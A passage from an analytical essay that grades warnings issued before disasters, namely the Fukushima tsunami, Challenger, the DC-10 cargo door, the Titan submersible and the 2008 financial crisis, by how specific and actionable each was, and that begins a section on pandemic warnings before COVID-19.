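The earthquake of 11 March 2011 had a magnitude of 9.0 and a tsunami magnitude of 9.1. Water stood up to 5.5 metres deep around the main buildings, where the ground is 10 metres above the sea, so it reached a height of about 15.5 metres. The match with the 15.7 metres that TEPCO's consultants calculated in 2008 is partly a coincidence, though people often conclude from it that the calculation was almost exactly right. In the calculation, only the south-east edge of the site got a wave that high, and the sea on the eastern front stayed below the level of the site. The real tsunami came over the eastern side as well, and the water near the buildings was about twice as deep as calculated.

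### Would a wall have stopped it?

In the best-known verdict on the accident, an independent commission appointed by the Japanese parliament and led by Kiyoshi Kurokawa concluded in July 2012 that it was man-made. The commission held that TEPCO and the regulators could and should have foreseen and prevented the accident. It also found that both had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity.

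Judges have been less sure. Evacuees sued the state for failing to make TEPCO act, and JAIF, a nuclear industry body, notes that the high courts had found against the state in three of the four cases that reached the Supreme Court. In one of them, the Sendai High Court held that the responsible minister could have foreseen a tsunami above the height of the site by the end of 2002 and should have used his powers by the end of 2006. In June 2022 the Supreme Court reversed that ruling, with one justice dissenting. The majority reasoned that an order would probably have led TEPCO to build a seawall based on the 2008 calculation, mainly on the south-east side. The real tsunami was far larger and also came from the east, so in the majority's view a lot of water would probably have got in anyway and the reactors might well have lost power.

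Justice Kusano Koichi also considered, reactor by reactor, what would have happened if the earthquake had been exactly the size the government committee expected. He concluded that most of the emergency power would probably have failed, but that the smaller earthquake would not have cut off power from outside, so the reactors would very likely have survived even without a wall. He admitted that this depended partly on luck. For example, reactor 3 happened to be drawing its power through reactor 2 that day because of construction work. If he is right, the plant could have withstood the tsunami that TEPCO neglected, and the obvious precaution against it would not have kept out the larger one that came.

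The majority's argument is strong for walls but weaker if other measures were available. The shareholders who later sued TEPCO's managers said the company could have put an emergency power source on higher ground, Terra Daily reports. Watertight doors were another possibility. Justice Kanno answered that Japanese practice before 2011 was to keep the whole site dry, and that he could find no expert who had seriously argued for anything more. That is a reasonable way to decide whether a ministry broke the law, since it would be unfair to punish officials for not ordering what nobody recommended. But it shows only that people were not considering such measures, and is little evidence of whether the measures would have worked.

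Some evidence suggests they would have. The DC power panel and battery of reactor 3 sat on a half-basement level, escaped the flood, and helped keep its cooling going for about 35 hours. Kanno mentioned the option of suspending the reactors until a wall was ready. Reactor 4 was already shut down for inspection, with its fuel in a storage pool. It lost all power and nobody added water for more than eight days, but the fuel apparently stayed covered.

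Whether such measures were worth their price in 2008 is a separate question. A 20% chance in 30 years is about 0.7% a year. The loss was at least 13.3 trillion yen, judging by the damages a Tokyo court later awarded against TEPCO's managers. On those figures, TEPCO should have been willing to spend up to about 100 billion yen a year on prevention, and rather less given that the 20% chance covered the whole length of the trench. Watertight doors and a generator on the hill behind the plant would surely have cost less than that, but closing the plant for several years might have cost more.

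### The rulings on foreseeability

That Tokyo judgment, also from 2022, reached the opposite conclusion from the Supreme Court's. The district court held that the long-term assessment had "considerable scientific reliability", as The Asahi Shimbun reports, and that a nuclear operator must guard against even a remote possibility. It called the decision to put off countermeasures "extremely irrational and unforgivable", in the translation that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre carries.

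In 2025 the higher courts ruled for the managers. In March the Supreme Court finalized the acquittals of Muto and another former vice president, Ichiro Takekuro, whom a citizens' panel had charged over the deaths of more than 40 hospital patients during the evacuation. Theirs was the only criminal trial over the accident, according to Arab News (2025). In June the Tokyo High Court overturned the 13.3 trillion yen award. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the presiding judge said TEPCO should have respected the government's assessment, but that the assessment was not a sufficient basis for rushing into construction work, and that the tsunami that destroyed the plant was "not foreseeable". The shareholders' lawyer said he would appeal. According to *The State of Fukushima’s Recovery 15 Years after 3/11*, the Supreme Court dismissed nine more appeals by evacuees in January 2026,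 which left in place lower-court rulings that TEPCO, but not the state, must compensate them.

The High Court's phrase "not foreseeable" concerned whether the evidence was strong enough to oblige managers to act at once, not whether anyone had given a warning. The specificity score does not depend on that question, and no court has disputed that TEPCO had a calculation of a 15.7-metre wave. The June 2022 ruling matters more for the grade because it addresses whether acting on the warning would have helped. CNIC, a Japanese anti-nuclear group, complains that the court avoided a clear answer on foreseeability in that case, but the judgment is more useful for grading because the majority instead assumed that the state had acted on the assessment and considered what would have followed.

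### The grades

| Warning | Specificity | Actionable |
|---|---|---|
| Corps field test, 1985 | 0 (a sign) | No |
| "Washing Away", 2002 | 3, or 2 if the mechanism must match | Yes for evacuation, no for the canal walls |
| Hurricane Pam, 2004 | 3, or 2 on the same ground | Yes for rescue and shelter, no for the canal walls |
| Weather Service bulletin, 2005 | 2, since it described wind damage | For evacuation only, and late |
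| Long-term assessment, 2002 | 2 | No, it proposed no measure |
| TEPCO's calculation, 2008 | 3, or 2 if it must mention the reactors | Probably |
| Jogan research, 2001 to 2009 | 2 | Doubtful, the modelled wave was too low |

The 2008 calculation loses a point on the strict reading because it covers only the water, not a resulting loss of power or meltdown. The rule against combining documents would normally keep the score at 2, but that rule is meant for fragments held by different parties. If the parliamentary commission is right, TEPCO had both halves of the warning, so a 3 seems fairer. The "probably" in the last column is a judgement about doors and generators rather than walls, based on the fact that TEPCO's engineers had started to examine countermeasures and had almost three years left. If a seawall was the only realistic choice in 2008, the entry would be "no".

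Katrina does not fit a single class. Along the drainage canals it was a surprise in mechanism, because the measures people were calling for would not have kept the canal walls standing. In the eastern districts, and for people without cars, officials had a specific warning but only an unfinished plan for responding to it, so the warning counts as unheeded. The evacuation went far better than planners had expected, so on that evidence alone officials acted on the warning, but not enough. The disaster as a whole could be classed as a surprise in mechanism with a score of 2 or as an unheeded warning with a score of 3, and neither reading is clearly better.

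For Fukushima, the high reading is more convincing. A tsunami from the Japan Trench flooded the plant, much as the calculation had indicated it might, and the company had done almost nothing. Even Justice Kusano thought the expected tsunami and the real one were the same in nature. Still, three of the Supreme Court's justices concluded that heeding the warning in the normal way would probably have made no difference, so the count should include a low reading in which the size and direction of the wave were a surprise.

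## Grading the warnings before the Challenger launch and other engineering failures

TEPCO had almost three years to act on its tsunami calculation, while NASA had less than a day between its contractor's written recommendation not to launch the space shuttle Challenger and the launch on 28 January 1986. Engineers can usually identify the part that worries them, and companies keep their memos, so the documents before an engineering failure should be easier to grade than those before a flood. But Challenger and the DC-10 airliner are standard cases in engineering ethics courses because somebody wrote a memo, so they have the same selection bias as the cases in *Warnings*.

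### A joint that opened when it should have closed

The shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters were stacks of steel segments. At each joint, the rim of one segment fitted into a slot in the next, and two thin rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed the gap against hot gas. At ignition, rising pressure was supposed to push the first ring into the gap. The second ring was a backup.

In a 1977 test of this design, pressure bent the metal faces of the joint apart, according to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*. The contractor, Morton Thiokol, had calculated that they would close. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, objected to the design. In January 1978 John Miller, a branch chief there, signed a memo calling the use of shims (thin metal strips) to tighten the joint "mandatory to prevent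 hot gas leaks and resulting catastrophic failure". He got no answer, and a year later sent a second memo calling Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable". The commission found no reply to that one either.

By December 1982, Marshall's managers had accepted that the second ring might not seal once the joint had bent. They reclassified the joint as "Criticality 1", meaning a single failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. NASA then waived its rule requiring a backup. Several managers told the commission they had still believed the second ring would work in all but the worst cases.

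Nobody had expected hot gas to touch the rings, but on the second flight, in 1981, it burned 0.053 inches into one of them. After more damage in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches. A ring missing 0.095 inches had still held in a laboratory test, so managers judged the damage acceptable, with a margin of about 5%. In April 1985 a ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches and never sealed. The second ring was also burned, but it held. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, placed a formal constraint on further launches but waived it for each of the six flights before Challenger's last.

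The engineers had also made the damage more frequent. They checked the rings by pumping air into the joint, which blew holes in the protective putty and let jets of hot gas through at ignition. In 1984 they raised the test pressure to be more certain that the rings sealed. One of the first nine flights, before the change, had damage in the joints between segments, compared with more than half of the flights afterwards. Witnesses from both organizations said they had understood the connection between the test pressure and the damage.

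### Boisjoly's memo

Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, sent a memo to the company's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, on 31 July 1985. He wrote that if a joint between segments failed as the nozzle joint had, it would be a "jump ball" whether the backup seal held, and the result could be "a catastrophe of the highest order". He feared losing a shuttle, its crew and the launch pad, and he asked for a dedicated team to fix the joint. In the Online Ethics Center's *Pre-Disaster Background*, Boisjoly recalls that his boss stamped the memo "COMPANY PRIVATE" and that few people saw it.

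Thiokol did form a team, which first met on 15 August. Four days later, managers from Thiokol and Marshall told NASA headquarters that the lack of a good second seal was "most critical" but that it was safe to keep flying. In another memo that the Online Ethics Center reproduces, Boisjoly's colleague Arnold Thompson proposed thicker shims and a fatter ring as a stopgap, because some of the better solutions would take years. In October, Robert Ebeling, another Thiokol manager, opened a report with "HELP!" and complained that others in the company were obstructing the team.

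In the passages of the July memo that the commission quotes, Boisjoly does not mention cold. He was reacting to the damaged nozzle joint, from a launch at 75°F. The evidence about temperature came from an earlier flight and a lab test. In January 1985 a shuttle had flown with its joints at 53°F, the coldest so far, and soot had blown past two of the rings between segments. Thiokol then squeezed a ring between metal plates and drew the plates apart. The joint had to seal within a fraction of a second. At 100°F the rubber stayed in contact with the metal, but at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it still hadn't recovered after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

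### The teleconference

On 27 January 1986, the forecast for the next morning's launch was about 26°F. According to the Rogers Commission's chronology, at 5:45 that evening Thiokol thought NASA should wait until noon or the afternoon. Three hours later, Thiokol's engineers faxed their charts to NASA for a longer call. Boisjoly argued that a cold, hard O-ring would move into place too slowly, like a brick shoved into a crack instead of a sponge, and that by then the backup ring might not work. Lund recommended not launching below 53°F.

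George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that the rule might ground the shuttle until April. Someone pointed out that soot had also got past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F. When NASA's managers asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't.

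Thiokol asked for five minutes off the call and took about thirty. Boisjoly and Thompson kept arguing until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager in the room, then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. At about 11 p.m. the company rejoined the call and recommended launching. It called the temperature data inconclusive and said that an O-ring could lose three times as much rubber as in the worst previous case and still seal.

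The joints were at about 31°F when Challenger lifted off. The seals between the two lower segments of the right booster failed, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds into the flight.

### The flights missing from the plot

The data that Boisjoly needed was already in the company's records. A graph of past damage played an important part in the teleconference, according to a 1989 article by the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley. (Cherry reprints the article's introduction in *Challenger*.) The graph showed the number of damaged rings against temperature for the seven flights with damage between segments. Three rings were damaged on the coldest flight, two on the warmest and one on each of the others. The points form a U, so the participants concluded that temperature had no visible effect. They had left out the flights without damage because they believed those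 flights added no information.

| Joint temperature | Flights with damage | Flights without damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 16 |

The Rogers Commission gives the second row as three damaged flights out of twenty. One of the twenty is the fourth shuttle flight, whose boosters sank before anyone could inspect them, so nineteen is the better total. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest is

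C(19,3) / C(23,7) = 969 / 245,157

or about 0.4%. This overstates the evidence a little, since the commission drew the line between cold and warm after seeing the data. Still, a table of four numbers would have answered the objection about the 75°F flight.

It would not have shown that the shuttle was likely to be lost, because damage is not failure and no joint between segments had ever failed in flight. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley tried to estimate that risk too. They fitted logistic regressions to the 23 flights with known results. In such a model, the logarithm of the odds of damage changes in a straight line with temperature:

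log(p / (1 − p)) = a + bT

Here p is the probability of damage, T is the temperature, and a and b are fitted to the data. They combined this with an analysis of how damage leads to failure, and estimated that the probability of a catastrophic failure was at least 13% at 31°F and at least 2% at 60°F. The estimate for 31°F is less certain because that is 22 degrees colder than any flight in the data.

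On these numbers, waiting for a warmer day would have cut the risk by about 11 percentage points. For an orbiter worth more than $1 billion, that reduction was worth at least $110 million before counting the crew, surely far more than the cost of a short delay. A permanent ban on cold launches would have cost more, and Mulloy seems to have been objecting partly to that.

According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, the commission saw the disaster as a failure to prevent "a predictable accident". But at a risk of 13%, about seven in eight launches would have survived. If Challenger had returned safely, Lund's recommendation would probably have looked like a false alarm.

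### Was the warning ignored?

The commission blamed a flawed decision process. It concluded that Thiokol's management reversed its position at Marshall's urging, and against the views of its own engineers, "to accommodate a major customer". It also found that Thiokol's objections had not reached senior officials. The four most senior officials it asked, including the launch director and the head of the shuttle program, all testified that they had not known of them. The launch director said he would not have launched if he had known.

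The sociologist Diane Vaughan disputed the usual reading of this story ten years later in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the study on which Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* bases its account of the teleconference. She argued that the managers weighed the engineers' argument by the ordinary rules of their organization and judged it unproven, rather than knowingly gambling with the crew's lives. Those rules had shifted through what she called the normalization of deviance. Each time a ring came back burned and the shuttle survived, engineers and managers expanded the range of damage they considered acceptable, until damage that would have alarmed them in 1981 had become routine.

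The record of burned rings fits this well, as does much of the testimony. Mulloy said that the launch broke no written rule and that his office settled many such problems without telling his superiors. Michael Weeks, who signed the 1983 waiver at headquarters, remembered the boosters as "probably one of the least worrisome things we had".

Vaughan's account fits the last evening less well. Lund and Boisjoly testified that contractors normally had to prove in a review that the shuttle was ready to fly, but that night NASA expected Thiokol to prove that it wasn't. If they are right, the managers judged the warning unproven by the reverse of the usual standard. Vaughan may still be right that nobody noticed the change, since Lund said he only realized it days later.

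The managers spent more than two hours arguing about the warning, so "ignored" describes their behavior poorly. The warning still counts as unheeded on either account, because the engineers asked for a delay over the cold and did not get one.

| Warning | Specificity | Actionable |
|---|---|---|
| Miller's first memo, 1978 | 3, or 2 if "catastrophic failure" is too vague | Yes |
| Criticality 1 listing, 1982 | None, a reassurance | No |
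| Boisjoly's memo, 1985 | 3 | Doubtful, it asked for a team |
| Thiokol's first recommendation, 1986 | 3, or 2 if the charts must state the loss | Yes |

The 1982 listing is an odd case because it described the loss of the crew and how it would happen while explaining why it was acceptable to keep flying. Boisjoly's memo is more famous, but Thiokol gave him roughly what he asked for. It is unclear whether a better-supported team would have had Thompson's stopgap ready within six months.

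Thiokol's recommendation of 27 January is the only warning graded so far that passes the strict test. It identified the right mechanism, vehicle and day, and called for a measure that was easy to take. It also reached people who could act on it, because Hardy had said he would not overrule the contractor. But delaying the launch would not have repaired the joint. At a risk of 2% per launch, the chance of losing at least one shuttle in another 24 launches is about 38%. The redesign that Marshall's engineers wanted in the 1970s would have dealt with the cause.

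Challenger scores 3 and counts as an unheeded warning. It could instead score 2 because the charts didn't say that the shuttle could be lost, but it would still count as unheeded.

### The DC-10 cargo door

On 12 June 1972, the rear cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 came off in flight near Windsor, Ontario. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1973) attributed this to latches that had not engaged properly. The door could look shut when it wasn't. The sudden loss of pressure in the hold made the cabin floor above it collapse, but the crew managed to land.

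Dan Applegate was director of product engineering at Convair, the subcontractor that had built the DC-10's fuselage and doors. On 27 June he wrote to his superior that the plane's cargo doors seemed bound to come open in the next twenty years. MiGFlug's *Turkish Airlines 981* quotes him as adding, "I would expect this to usually result in the loss of the airplane."

Less than two years later, in March 1974, a Turkish Airlines DC-10 lost the same door soon after leaving Paris, and all 346 people on board died. According to the FAA, the American aviation regulator, the door came off at about 11,000 feet, the floor gave way, the damage impaired the flight controls, and the aircraft hit the ground 77 seconds later. Applegate's memo fairly clearly scores 3.

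It is less clear whether the warning was actionable. Design News' *Designed for Disaster* identifies the recipient as J.B. Hurt, who managed Convair's support for the DC-10. He could press the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, but could not ground the aircraft.

The investigators also warned the FAA, sending it a safety recommendation in 1972. The FAA would ordinarily have responded with a directive that had the force of law. Its head instead made a "gentleman's agreement" that McDonnell Douglas would send airlines service bulletins, according to the encyclopedia article *DC-10 Case*. The article attributes this choice to the agency's second duty of promoting the industry. The FAA did not order the changes until three days after the Paris crash. The order relied on bulletins that McDonnell Douglas had issued between May and July 1972, as the NTSB (1974) noted in a letter to the agency.

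The fix had existed on paper for twenty months. This counts as an unheeded warning even though the FAA and the manufacturer both acted, because the danger plainly called for more than a bulletin that airlines could put off. Normalization of deviance explains little here, since the door had failed dramatically once and nobody had years of harmless failures to get used to.

### The Titan submersible

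In June 2023 OceanGate's submersible Titan imploded on a dive to the Titanic wreck, killing all five people aboard. The best-known warnings date from 2018. That January David Lochridge, the company's director of marine operations, reported in writing that OceanGate had not properly tested the carbon-fibre hull, and also questioned the window. OceanGate fired him and later sued him. In March, submersible industry experts wrote a letter addressed to the chief executive, Stockton Rush, saying that his experimental approach could end in catastrophe and urging him to have an outside body certify the vessel.

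The US Coast Guard concluded in its final report, in August 2025, that the deaths were preventable. *Titan submersible implosion final report critical of CEO's inadequate oversight* (Deliso, 2025) reports that people had repeatedly warned Rush how dangerous the vessel was. The investigators also found that the company had intimidated employees who raised alarms (DredgeWire, *OceanGate Submersible Implosion Findings*, 2025). According to the Jerusalem Post's account of the report, the window was rated to 650 metres, and Titan repeatedly went to about 3,800. The window is not necessarily what failed, however. Sea Technology's *USCG Report* lists the main contributing factors as inadequate design, certification, maintenance and inspection, which is close to what the industry's experts had complained about.

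Their letter scores 2, because they named the vessel and the kind of harm but not how it would happen. Lochridge's report scores 3 if his criticism of the hull counts as a mechanism. Both warnings were actionable, since Rush could have paid for testing and certification at any time in the next five years. Of the three cases, this is the closest to the popular picture of a leader who hears a warning and dismisses it. But the failure killed five people and destroyed a vessel worth far less than $1 billion, so it falls below the threshold for a catastrophe and is not counted.

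## Grading the warnings before the 2008 financial crisis

Only a few engineers knew enough about Challenger's joints to warn about them, but thousands of people publish economic forecasts, so some would be expected to have predicted trouble before 2008. Establishing what they predicted is harder, because the crisis consisted of several events and different people foresaw different ones.

American house prices stopped rising in the summer of 2006, and a growing number of subprime borrowers (those with poor credit) stopped paying their mortgages. Banks had packaged these mortgages into securities and sold many of them, but banks and the investment vehicles they sponsored also held many, which they financed with short-term loans. Some of these loans had to be renewed every night. In August 2007 many lenders refused to renew because they could not tell who held the bad mortgages. This was a run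 on the banks by other financial firms instead of by depositors, and it became a panic when the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. Fratianni and Marchionne (2009) argue that subprime defaults cannot account for the severity of the crisis, because the financial system had already become fragile for other reasons. On that view, someone who predicted only the housing bust missed most of what made the crisis so severe.

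### House prices, the dollar and the banks

More people predicted the housing bust than any other part of the crisis. Robert Shiller, a Yale economist who helped create the standard index of American house prices, wrote in 2005 that further rises in stocks and housing could end in large falls and possibly a worldwide recession, though he called this outcome extreme and not inevitable. In August 2006 he and Karl Case added rising foreclosures and "serious trouble in financial markets" to the risks. Both statements appear in Dirk Bezemer's *No One Saw This Coming* (2009). So does Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan's assurance to Congress in February 2005 that he did not expect a housing bubble to collapse.

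People who doubted the warnings could reasonably argue that, judging by other recent housing booms, an American crash would be an exception. *Debunking Nouriel Roubini on UK, Australian and NZ Housing* (skirchner, 2006) quotes the blogger Felix Salmon, who had looked at housing booms around the world over the previous decade and found hardly any that had ended in a hard landing.

Others worried that foreigners would stop lending to America, which was heavily in debt to them, and that the dollar would plunge and interest rates would jump. Rodrigo de Rato, who ran the International Monetary Fund (IMF), said in May 2006 that the imbalances behind this debt might unwind abruptly, and that a slowing housing market could set this off. But in the autumn of 2008 the dollar rose, as frightened investors bought US government debt. Shrinking the trade deficit, the obvious precaution against a dollar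 collapse, would have done little to help banks that could not renew their loans.

Very few people described the run beforehand. The fullest account was probably Raghuram Rajan's *The Greenspan Era*, a speech to central bankers at the annual Jackson Hole meeting in Wyoming on 27 August 2005. Rajan was the IMF's chief economist but spoke in a personal capacity. He argued that fund managers' pay rewards success more than it punishes failure, because investors pour money into funds with high returns and are slower to leave funds with poor ones. This tempts managers to take "tail" risks, which usually bring a steady income but occasionally a severe loss. A manager who sells guarantees against default, for example, seems to outperform his rivals until somebody defaults. Managers also copy one another, because losing money is less embarrassing when everyone else has lost it too. Low interest rates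 encourage both the risk-taking and the copying.

Rajan doubted that banks could steady the system. They sold many of their loans but often kept the riskiest part, which they could hedge only if markets kept working. When Russia's default frightened investors in 1998, money had flowed into banks because people thought they were safe. But in the longer paper behind the speech, *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* (2005), he warned that if the banks themselves had losses and nobody knew where the losses were, "the inter-bank market could freeze up" and a full-blown financial crisis could follow. The inter-bank market froze two years later, for much the reason he had given.

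He was far from certain about any of this. He thought the changes in finance had made society better off but might also have created a "greater (albeit still small) probability of a catastrophic meltdown".

Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, had been making related arguments for several years. According to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Early Analysis and Diagnosis of Factors Leading to the Crisis*, Claudio Borio and William White urged central banks in 2003 to take account of credit growth and asset prices when setting interest rates. In 2004 Borio disputed the common belief that banks were less vulnerable to a funding crisis because they could now sell more of their assets. He thought the growth of markets for those assets might even make such a crisis more likely.

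### What Roubini predicted

Nouriel Roubini's talk at the IMF on 7 September 2006 is the most famous warning, and people often remember it as more specific than it was. According to a New York Times profile published two years later, excerpted by the blogger Nick in *Dr. Doom* (2008), he described mass mortgage defaults, the unravelling of trillions of dollars of mortgage-backed securities and a global financial system "shuddering to a halt". His closing summary, reproduced in *The Return of Dr. Doom*, was milder. He thought that a recession was very likely "by next year", that housing would help cause it, and that the Federal Reserve would cut interest rates without preventing it.

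That is a forecast of a recession, and the United States had a recession in 2001 without a banking panic. Roubini had gone further on his blog a week earlier, writing that the troubles of subprime lenders might signal more severe distress for housing lenders in general. The IMF's evaluators also credit him with asking, in 2006, which institutions held the mortgage risk. So he had raised part of the banking problem, but it was not the main point of the summary.

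### Bezemer's twelve names

Bezemer, an economist at the University of Groningen, wanted to test the claim, made by many officials after the crisis, that no one had seen it coming. He searched for people who had predicted it and applied four criteria. They had to show how they reached their conclusion and explain how a fall in property prices would lead to a recession. The prediction also had to be public and in their own words, and give some indication of timing.

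Twelve people passed, among them Shiller, Roubini, the economists Dean Baker and Wynne Godley, the stockbroker Peter Schiff and a Danish graduate student, Jens Kjaer Sørensen. The claim that nobody saw a housing-led recession coming is therefore false. But the timing rule excluded Rajan and Borio, two of the people who had written most directly about how bank funding could fail. The people who predicted when the crisis would start seem mostly to have been different from those who explained how it would work.

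Schiff is a partial exception. According to Bezemer, Schiff's early 2007 book predicted that the mortgage giants Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would fail and that the American financial sector would collapse. The government did have to rescue Fannie and Freddie in September 2008. Schiff also expected the dollar to collapse.

### Skill or luck

Bezemer raises the objection that, among so many forecasters, some will be right by chance, like a stopped clock. He argues that his twelve shared a theory, which random guessers would not, because they all paid attention to debt and to the balance sheets of households and firms, which most official models left out.

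This is a partial answer, because his sample includes only people who were right. Someone who followed the same theory and predicted a crash in 1996 would not be in it. The shared concern about debt could simply be common among pessimists.

Repeating a forecast also improves a pessimist's chance of being right. In *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (2018), Zidong An, João Tovar Jalles and Prakash Loungani found that recessions occurred in about 12% of the years they studied across 63 economies. If each year is treated as independent, someone who predicts a recession every year for six years has about a 54% chance (1 − 0.88⁶) of being right at least once. In September 2001, six years before the recession began, Kurt Richebächer, one of the twelve, wrote that the housing bubble would implode "in the foreseeable future" and cause a deep recession.

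Roubini's wider record is mixed. His prediction of a recession by 2007 was only just right, since the recession officially began that December. The New York Sun's *Frightening Talk of a Monster Recession* (2006) gives his forecast for growth in 2007 as −2%, against a Wall Street consensus of 2.5% to 3%. The economy grew by about 2%, so the consensus was much closer. He did better on the recession's length. In 2008, the moderator of the Council on Foreign Relations' *World Economic Update* read out his prediction that it would last four to six quarters, and it lasted six.

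Stephen Keen fares worse. In December 2006 he wrote that Australia would be in recession long before it reversed the rise in its debt, and that it might already be in one. Bezemer counted this as a successful prediction in June 2009, when official forecasters expected the Australian economy to shrink that year. The economy grew instead, and Australia was one of the few rich countries to avoid a recession.

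Luck is a less convincing explanation for Rajan's warning, although he didn't give a date. Many people predict downturns, but it is hard to guess that managers' pay would lead to hidden risks, and that those risks would lead banks to stop trusting each other.

### What the consensus missed

Loungani, who had invited Roubini to the IMF, later recalled that Roubini "sounded like a madman in 2006". Professional forecasters as a group did not expect what he predicted. An and colleagues studied 153 recessions, defined as years in which output fell, in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. They checked whether the average growth forecast for the country had turned negative before each recession.

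| Date of forecast | Recessions foreseen | Share of the 153 | False alarms | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 3% | 8 | 38% |
| October of the year before | 14 | 9% | 18 | 44% |
| April of the same year | 84 | 55% | 27 | 76% |
| October of the same year | 118 | 77% | 33 | 78% |

The share of the 153 measures how often a warning came, and the share of alarms that were right measures how reliable the warnings were. Unlike the lone pessimist, the consensus almost never gives early warning of a recession, but even its earliest alarms were right three times as often as the 12% base rate. Morningstar's *Can Economists Help Investors Avoid Recessions?* finds a similar pattern among American forecasters, whose recession calls usually came late but included only two false alarms, in 1988 and 2022.

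Forecasters did no better in 2008. In January 2008, the consensus forecast was that the US economy would grow by about 3% in 2009, but output fell by about 3%. VoxEU reports that the consensus had not predicted any of the 62 recessions of 2008 and 2009 as the year before each one was ending. An and colleagues suggest that forecasters may lack either the information to predict recessions or the incentive, since a wrong prediction may hurt them more than a correct one would help. They lean somewhat towards a lack of information, because forecasters also miss strong booms.

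These figures do not mean that 97% of recessions had no warning a year ahead. If four out of five forecasters expect growth of 3% and the fifth expects a fall of 2%, the average forecast is growth of 2%. If a recession followed, it would count as having had a warning, even though the consensus forecast was for growth.

In April 2006, eight months after Rajan's speech, the IMF's *Transcript of a Press Conference on the Global Financial Stability Report* (2006) called the near-term outlook for stability "as good as it gets". That same year, a team of the IMF's own financial experts wrote in a background paper that banks in several countries were heavily exposed to American mortgages through securities, and that nobody really knew where the risk had ended up, which could lead to "financial contagion". The IMF did not include this warning in its regular reviews of the American economy. Its Independent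 Evaluation Office later found that the reviews had played down the risk of a major fall in house prices and had not warned about the packaging of subprime loans.

### Could anyone have acted?

Congress created the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission to establish what had caused the crisis. In January 2011 six of its ten members concluded that the crisis had been avoidable, and blamed weak regulation and excessive risk-taking by financial firms. Three of the four dissenters, Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas, put more weight on a worldwide credit bubble, and pointed out that large banks had also failed in European countries with different rules. The fourth, Peter Wallison, agreed with the majority that a different policy would have prevented the crisis, but he blamed American housing policy for encouraging risky mortgages.

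Rajan had suggested that fund managers keep perhaps 10% of their pay in the assets they managed until a year after they left, and that supervisors look beyond banks to firms such as hedge funds. The rule on pay might not have achieved much, since Lehman's senior managers owned a lot of its stock when it failed. Wider supervision was a better idea, because much of the run happened outside ordinary banks.

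Rajan's audience could have acted on his warning. Donald Kohn, a governor of the Federal Reserve, responded the same morning in *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper* (2005). He called the paper "interesting and stimulating" and said that Greenspan's belief in private interest and technological change had greatly influenced his own view.

| Warning | Specificity | Actionable |
|---|---|---|
| Borio and White, 2003 | 1 | Possibly, through higher interest rates |
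| Rajan, 2005 | 3, or 2 if "meltdown" is too vague a size | Partly, through wider supervision |
| Shiller, 2005 and 2006 | 2 | Doubtful, the boom was nearly over |
| Roubini's talk, 2006 | 2 | No, he expected rate cuts to fail |
| IMF background paper, 2006 | 2 | No, it asked only for further attention |
| Schiff's book, 2007 | 3, or 2 if it must describe the run | No, it was advice to investors |

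The crisis scores 3 on the high reading and counts as an unheeded warning. It scores 2 on the low reading and counts as a surprise in mechanism, because most people who foresaw trouble expected an ordinary recession or a fall in the dollar, and precautions against those would not have stopped the run.

The high reading seems somewhat better. Central bankers heard Rajan's concerns two years before the freeze, and little came of his proposals in that time. In their defence, he had told them the probability was small, but he had also said that large enough consequences could justify action despite the uncertainty.

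## Grading the warnings before COVID-19

Economists disagreed before 2008 about whether a crisis was coming, but hardly any epidemiologist before 2020 doubted that there would be another pandemic. Three influenza pandemics in the twentieth century had each killed at least a million people. Anyone who wrote that a pandemic would come some day was bound to be right, so these general predictions showed little foresight. The warnings are better graded by how close they came to describing the COVID-19 virus and whether governments could have used them.

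Warnings from before the outbreak also need to be graded separately from those of its first weeks, when writers had patients to study and no longer had to imagine the disease.

### The bat viruses

SARS, a pneumonia caused by a coronavirus, infected more than 8,000 people in 2002 and 2003 and killed over 700 of them. Researchers then found related viruses in horseshoe bats. In *Review of Bats and SARS*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2006) wrote that this discovery raised the possibility of outbreaks from other bat coronaviruses. A year later, Vincent Cheng and three colleagues in Hong Kong gave a stronger warning in *Clinical Microbiology Reviews*. They called the combination of the viruses in bats and the habit of eating exotic mammals in southern China "a time bomb", and said that new viruses might emerge from animals or laboratories.

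In a 2015 experiment published in Nature Medicine, Vineet Menachery and colleagues tested the danger by taking the spike protein, which a coronavirus uses to enter cells, from one of the bat viruses and putting it into a SARS virus adapted to mice. The hybrid grew well in cells from human airways, and the SARS antibodies and vaccine they tested gave little protection against it. *Bat origin of human coronaviruses* (Hu, Ge and colleagues, 2015) noted that some natural bat viruses could enter cells through the same receptor as the SARS virus.

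These scientists named the right family of viruses, and Cheng's group also described a way for one to reach people. None of them estimated how many people might die, so the warnings score 2. The obvious response to Cheng's paper was to restrict the wildlife trade, but whether that would have prevented COVID-19 depends on where the virus came from, which is still disputed. The obvious response to Menachery's paper was to develop vaccines and drugs against the whole family of viruses, which would have taken years.

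### Two exercises and a report

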